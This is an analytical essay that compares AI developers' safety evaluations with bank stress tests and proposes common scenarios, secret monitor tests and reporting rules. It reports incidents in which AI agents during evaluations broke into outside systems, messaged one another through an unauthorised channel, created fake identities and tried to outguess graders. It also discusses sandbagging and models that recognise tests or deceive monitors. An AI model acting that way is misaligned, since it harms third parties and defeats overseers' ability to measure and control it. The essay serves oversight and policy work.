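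These decisions are good evidence that poor results can stop a release, even when the delay is expensive. They don't show how often a company released a model that had barely passed. Both companies also set their own standards and could have changed them.

Competition makes it harder for developers to commit to pausing. Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but its current policy has no pause commitment that applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Competition is less of a problem for bank stress tests because the supervisor can impose the same test on every bank.

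### The evaluation that reached outside systems

Testing a dangerous model can cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of a research model the company never intended to release, so a check done only before public release would have come too late.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), three features of the tests contributed to the incident. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. Finally, the agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead.

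The third problem was slow detection. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, so the company repaired the affected system and resumed the tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

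A test with only easy tasks stops measuring progress because the best models solve all of them. But including tasks that may have no solution can lead a persistent model to cheat.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment.

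Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in cyber tests for which it had deliberately given models internet access. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Independent testers can catch a developer's mistakes, but their tests can still be unsafe.

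The July incident also tested how well a developer responds when a safeguard fails, which developers seldom measure. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but does not specify how quickly the developer has to notice an escaped agent, stop it and warn the victims. Cyber stress tests for banks start after the defences have failed. OpenAI took eight days to raise the alarm, one more to connect the activity with Hugging Face and another to tell the public. A supervisor would want to measure these response times in a planned exercise before a real incident occurs.

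OpenAI has since adopted stricter isolation and now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says models also have to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's guidelines include investigations of earlier incidents. These steps are useful, although a written safety argument is closer to a bank's recovery plan than to a live recovery test.

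### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI based a new test on the July incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same benchmark in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

Astra may really behave better, but a model can also behave well because it recognises the test. The agents in July clearly recognised that they were being graded. Some had read the benchmark's published paper and code and tried to work out how the grading program would judge their answers. They got this wrong and spent days on work that could not have improved their scores.

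Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it break the rules in only 1% of tests. In 100 tests, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no violation at all, compared with 0.6% if the model never recognised a test. Running more tests of the same kind would give them a more precise estimate of the 1% rate, but would not bring that estimate closer to the 5% rate in real tasks.

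A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework tells testers to use methods that overcome this, or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could do. The upper limit is the safer choice, but testers have no obvious way to calculate it for an ability they have never seen the model use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two possibilities among the limitations of its misalignment assessment: models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Google DeepMind's framework now has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested).

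Penetration tests of banks avoid a similar problem because the employees who defend the systems are not told about them. An AI developer cannot hide an artificial environment from the model inside it, but it can make the environment more realistic or look for misbehaviour in records of ordinary use. Testing on live systems is the most realistic option, but also the most likely to harm someone.

### Who chooses the tests

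Developers choose most of their own tests and decide what the results mean. They have good reason to, since they know their models best, can test them before anyone else has access, and need to replace tests quickly when models become too capable for them. Anthropic stopped committing to prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. But frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to compare successive models or notice that a developer has dropped an inconvenient test.

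Outside reviewers provide some check on developers' testing. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to that of employees. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the alignment problems behind OpenAI's July incident and published their own report. Anthropic's policy describes how independent experts should review its risk reports, but requires a full review only when a report both covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information from the public version. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a full review. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

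Government institutes are more independent because they can write their own tests, as AISI did with its cyber ranges. Yet AISI needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release, and it cannot block the release if the results are bad. By contrast, a bank supervisor can order a bank to take a test and fix any weaknesses the test reveals.

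## What AI developers could borrow from supervisors

AI developers could copy most of the supervisors' test methods without waiting for a law, though they cannot give themselves a supervisor with legal powers. Developers mainly test what a model can do, while supervisors test how a bank would cope after something has gone wrong. Public debate about AI companies has mostly concerned outside evaluators and limits on capability, and has rarely mentioned stress tests by name. The case for borrowing the supervisors' methods therefore depends largely on whether each one would still work at a company whose product keeps changing.

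### One scenario for every developer

An outside body, such as AISI or its American counterpart CAISI, could write one emergency scenario and send it to every frontier developer on the same day, with the same questions and deadline. Developers now write their own scenarios, so a reassuring answer may mean that a company is well prepared or that it chose an easy emergency. AI labs have at least committed, under the White House Accords, to work on common standards, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

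The outside body would face the same choice that Baudino describes for banks, between examining each company and examining the whole system. Suppose a trick for getting around safeguards works on three companies' models, and each company needs six hours to block it. If each company learns of the trick only when people using it move over from the competitor that has just blocked it, attackers have 18 hours in total. If the first company warns the other two after one hour, attackers have seven hours. Separate tests would give a result of six hours for each company in both cases, so they would not show the effect of the warning.

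A common scenario also has to fit companies with different products. An instruction to suspend the model is useless to a company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The outside body could specify the harm and the deadline, and let each company work out how the emergency would unfold in its systems.

### After a safeguard has failed

A developer could also borrow the assumption that prevention has already failed. In one exercise, staff would learn that a copy of their best model is for sale. They would have to confirm the theft, work out which version the thieves have, and decide whom to warn. They could no longer restrict the stolen copy, so the exercise would mainly test how quickly they could help everybody else, for instance by giving defenders a stronger model.

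Developers spend heavily on preventing such a theft. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November was primarily meant to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights. Better security is worth a delay, but it doesn't show what the company would do immediately after a theft.

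So far the best evidence about how developers react comes from real accidents. OpenAI took eight days to raise the decisive alarm in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports another incident, in which the company's agents posted on a German wiki for two months. An exercise would measure the same reaction times without involving third parties.

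A company that practises for theft may start to treat it as normal and spend less on stopping it. Bank supervisors reduce this risk by also running penetration tests of the outer defences.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer's tests find that its model cannot break into well-defended networks. Ten days after release, an outside researcher writes software around the model that lets it do so. The number of people using the method starts at one and doubles every two hours, so after *t* hours it is 2^(*t*/2).

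The outside body decides it can accept about 16 such users before the developer restricts access. Because 2^(8/2) = 16, the tolerance is eight hours from the first credible report.

| Hour | What happens | What staff have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 22:00) | The researcher reports the method to the developer. | Who reads such reports at night, and whom they can wake |
| 1 | The engineer on duty opens the report. Somebody posts the method on a public forum. | Whether to restrict the model before confirming the report |
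| 3 | The engineer reproduces the attack in one of five attempts. | Whether one success is enough to act on |
| 4 | Logs show four accounts using the method. One is inside a hospital's network. | Whether to suspend the accounts, and who calls the hospital |
| 5 | Managers approve a filter that would also block 30% of legitimate security work. | Whether to exempt vetted defenders |
| 6 | The filter works on the developer's own service. A cloud company that resells the model needs five more hours. | Whether to cut off the reseller's customers |
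| 8 | The tolerance expires. | What to tell the public |
| 11 | The reseller's filter works. | Whether to ask the reseller for proof |
| 24 | A reworded version of the method gets past the filter. | Whether to withdraw the model, and what evidence would justify restoring it |

Staff would see one row at a time, and later rows would change with their decisions. At hour 8, testers with ordinary accounts would try the method on every service that offers the model. The developer would pass if none of 3,000 attempts succeeded, vetted defenders could still use the model, and the hospital had received a warning.

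If 3,000 attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. After 100 failures, they could rule out only rates above about 3%, which is too high when attackers can keep trying. Testers would also have to vary the wording to avoid repeating the same failure.

In this run the developer fails because the reseller finishes three hours late, by which time about 45 people have the method. Faster approval would not have been enough, since the reseller would still have finished at hour 9 if managers had approved the filter immediately at hour 3. The developer should therefore arrange to cut off the reseller's customers itself, which would have ended the danger at hour 6.

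A strict tolerance could encourage a company to switch off its model at every rumour. If only one report in 50 is genuine, a company that does this interrupts its customers 49 times unnecessarily. Those customers may include hospitals and security teams, which experienced such an interruption in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The outside body should therefore include some false reports and count an unnecessary shutdown as a failure.

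A company that has published its model's weights cannot pass this test. A company that plans to publish them should run the exercise before release and consider whether it could accept never being able to intervene afterward.

### Starting from a catastrophe

In a reverse test, the developer would choose an unacceptable harm and work back to the failures that could allow it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays *Politico*'s reporting, a draft federal bill by Anthropic sets the threshold for extreme harm at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, much lower than the threshold in OpenAI's framework. The bill's threshold would be the better starting point because many more sequences of events could lead to it.

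Working backwards can reveal that two safeguards share a weakness. Suppose a company filters what users ask and separately monitors what the model does, and each safeguard misses 10% of attacks. If they miss attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the company built both on the same AI model and one trick deceives both, 10% of attacks get through. Testing each safeguard alone would show a 10% miss rate in either case.

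*Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the nearest existing practice, which is threat simulation. Testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps towards a biological weapon, some with a model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Such a simulation works forwards from a threat that somebody has already chosen. A reverse test could help developers choose which threats to simulate.

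The written result would list ways to cause a disaster, so it would be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted to cause one. Developers could limit this danger by recording which safeguards failed and leaving out the technical steps. Like banks, they would also find only the causes they could imagine.

### The ability of the next model

Developers could write scenarios for a model that does not exist yet. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) offers one way to decide how capable that model should be. It predicts a future model's overall rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict the model's score on a particular benchmark. It gives a low forecast and a high one, depending on how much work goes into the tools and instructions around the model. A developer could take the high forecast for hacking and check whether its current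 filters, monitors and staff could handle a model that capable.

Developers can forecast the next public model better than bank supervisors can, because they often have a stronger model in house. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published measurements include an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. OpenAI already does a simple version of stress testing by planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cyber capability.

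Developers can forecast a model's score without knowing which dangerous ability will come next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" from coming models but says he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A developer would therefore need several versions of the scenario, perhaps one with a model that is much better at hacking and another with one much better at deceiving its monitors. At least one version should exceed the high forecast, because a forecast based on the trend will miss a jump.

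### Secret tests of the people on watch

A developer could also secretly test the staff who watch for alarms, as a penetration test does at a bank. A small control team could start a harmless program that behaves like an escaped agent, or copy a dummy file as large as the model's weights to an outside address. Little is public about whether developers already run such tests.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepts a 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring, but that figure does not measure how often someone acts on an alarm in time.

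Some of the monitors may be AI models, which makes part of the test easier than at a bank. The control team can show an AI monitor the same suspicious activity a thousand times, with small changes, and count how often it raises an alarm. The team cannot do that with an employee. But the monitor may recognise that the activity is artificial and respond differently, so the records it receives have to look like ordinary work.

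A secret test could do damage if an employee shut down a data centre to stop a simulated theft. Once staff know that such tests take place, they may also dismiss a real theft as another test. Someone on the control team would need to hear of every serious alarm immediately and be able to tell whether the test had caused it.

### Leg-ups for evaluators

Outside evaluators have limited time and may miss abilities that users later find. A commenter raised this concern in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum discussion, because AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to that model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

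Outside evaluators' access to AI developers is improving. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) appeared alongside the announcement of a pilot towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI.

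Developers could go further and give evaluators the result of a step that the model cannot complete. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model always fails at the sixth. A normal test would record only a failure. If the developer supplies the result of the sixth step and the model completes the remaining four, evaluators learn that the model lacks only one skill needed for the whole attack. If the next model has that skill, its success will look like a sudden jump to anyone who saw only the final scores.

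As with banks, the report would have to list every leg-up given to the testers, because tests without filters show what a thief could do with stolen weights, while tests with filters show what a customer could do. Such testing would also mean that more people handle versions of the model without safeguards. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may become reluctant to criticise it, especially if the company can end their access.

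### Repairs that carry over to the next model

A developer could write a remediation plan after every evaluation, as a bank does after a penetration test, and give it to an outside body. Having to name the cause of each problem before closing it might have led OpenAI's staff to investigate further before resuming the tests in early July.

Training a new AI model can bring back a fault that the developer had fixed in the old one, whereas a bank's repaired server normally stays repaired. Developers would therefore have to carry old findings over to each new model and retest them. If a developer has fixed 36 of 40 faults and six of those 36 return in the next model, it has ten open findings, but a list tied to the old model would still show four.

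The main danger is that a company marks findings as closed without fixing the problems. An outside body could check a random sample of the repairs and publish the number of overdue repairs. Attackers would learn very little from that number.

### No capital and few legal powers

A bank's solvency test estimates how much capital the bank would have left after a scenario's losses, and the result has consequences for the bank. If it starts with €10 billion of capital and loses €6 billion in the scenario, it has €4 billion left to absorb further losses, whatever causes them. AI developers have no comparable buffer for harm to others. If criminals use a model to do $5 billion of damage to hospitals, the hospitals bear the loss unless a court makes the developer pay, and compensation cannot reverse any deaths the attack causes.

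Spare time is perhaps the closest substitute. A developer that can restrict its model in six hours, when its tolerance is eight, has two hours in reserve for unexpected problems. That reserve helps against many kinds of misuse, but not once thieves have the weights.

AI developers' lack of bank-style capital is less of an obstacle to copying a cyber stress test, because that test does not directly determine a bank's capital either. Close scrutiny alone may have persuaded the weakest banks to spend more on security, as Abidi and colleagues argue. But those banks knew that the ECB could eventually raise their capital requirements, order them to fix weaknesses and check that they had done so, whereas a developer that runs the same test on itself can ignore the result.

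Outside bodies already have some powers over developers. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state implements it to affect AI governance elsewhere. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

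### Outside evaluators in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
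| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, block releases and require limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the draft's harm threshold |

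The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan proposal with independent audits, incident reporting and duties that depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted regulation to keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation. The sponsors of the more recent SAFE AI Act announced an outline on 19 November in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

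Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It comes closest to bank supervision, since officials would test models themselves before either employees or customers could use them. The bill would also shift some losses from victims to developers by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its largest weakness is that, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 14-fold in that time.

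Anthropic's draft has drawn the most criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model harder to stop legally than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

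Banks pay for their own red teams, so the rule that developers may pay their evaluators has a precedent. A payment that does not depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. An AI law could reduce that risk by having the authority assign a test manager to each evaluation, as in European bank tests.

The draft would also give evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger. That may be acceptable for an unreleased model. But in the worked example, the developer has eight hours in total to restrict access, so the report would arrive far too late.

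### How much of a test to publish

Developers will prepare for any test they can see. Leitner and Williams (2023) examine this problem for banks in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. Banks can game a stress test if regulators reveal its models, but keeping the models secret may lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing.

Both effects could occur at an AI company. Suppose a developer is considering a feature that helps security teams find flaws. The developer would earn $10 million if the feature passed a hidden evaluation and lose $40 million through delay if it failed. With a 75% chance of passing, the expected loss is $2.5 million (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40), so the developer drops a useful feature that would probably have passed. An easier test with a 90% chance of passing would give an expected gain of $5 million. Leitner and Williams find that regulators can solve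 the underinvestment problem with an easier test, but an easier evaluation would also let through a larger number of dangerous features.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, and the evaluation covers 20 of them. If the developer knows which 20 and fixes the model's behavior only in those, the model passes and still misbehaves almost as often in real use. If the evaluators choose 20 situations at random and keep them secret, they have an 88% chance of seeing the model misbehave at least once. Publishing a test also lets future models learn about it during training, a problem that banks do not have.

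Leitner and Williams conclude that some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a capital shortage would not be very costly. AI developers in a race have a high appetite for risk, which favors disclosure, but a danger that evaluators miss could be extremely costly, which weighs against it.

The Federal Reserve has tried a compromise for its solvency tests by disclosing some details of its models. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a short summary of the research, explains that until 2018 the Fed described the models only in broad terms. Since 2019 it has revealed more about certain equations and key variables and shown how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it has withheld the complete models. Lawmakers have objected to a newer transparency proposal, arguing that it would give banks the answer key, as Compliance Alliance's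 *Oops! All Answer Key* reports.

The best argument for openness is that secrecy damages trust. In *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, Guynn warns that secrecy will eventually undermine the Fed's political legitimacy. He would allow secrecy only to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm or to encourage firms to share confidential information. Even that standard would let AI evaluators withhold instructions for an attack, but not the rule they use to decide whether a company has passed.

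As a compromise, an AI evaluator could publish some parts of a test and keep others secret. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* distinguishes a bank test's scenarios from the models that estimate the resulting losses. An AI evaluator could publish the general emergency, the tolerance and the pass criterion so that developers could prepare. It would keep the date, the particular trick and the false reports secret until it retired the scenario, and then publish them. In the worked example, every developer would know about the eight-hour limit, and a developer that prepared only to meet it would still become safer.

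### The dispute over a shared limit

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss a limit on AI capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reported OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

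The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each token of a large body of text. If the model gave the correct tokens in a new text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and perplexity is e^loss. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki expects important new capabilities at a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

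On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argued that companies had to share the same rules so that cautious ones did not fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

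Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also described three drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures for these.

Loss does not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

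Companies could also get around the limit by changing their training so that a model's loss is worse but the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

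Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference if both companies used the same text. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same company.

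The measure still has some value despite these objections. Pachocki had already acknowledged several of them, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of later training. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a better system. Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks AI's share of the work on new models and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

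For a stress tester, a model's loss measures the size of the shock but not the company's ability to handle it, so it would work better as a trigger for a test than as a pass mark. When a model's loss crossed an agreed level, an outside body would run an exercise like the eight-hour one before the developer could continue. The trigger would have to be public, because companies plan large training runs months ahead, but the details of the exercise could stay secret. Cases like GPT-4o and o3, whose scores differed by 22 points despite roughly equal losses, would need a second trigger based on the finished model's capability.
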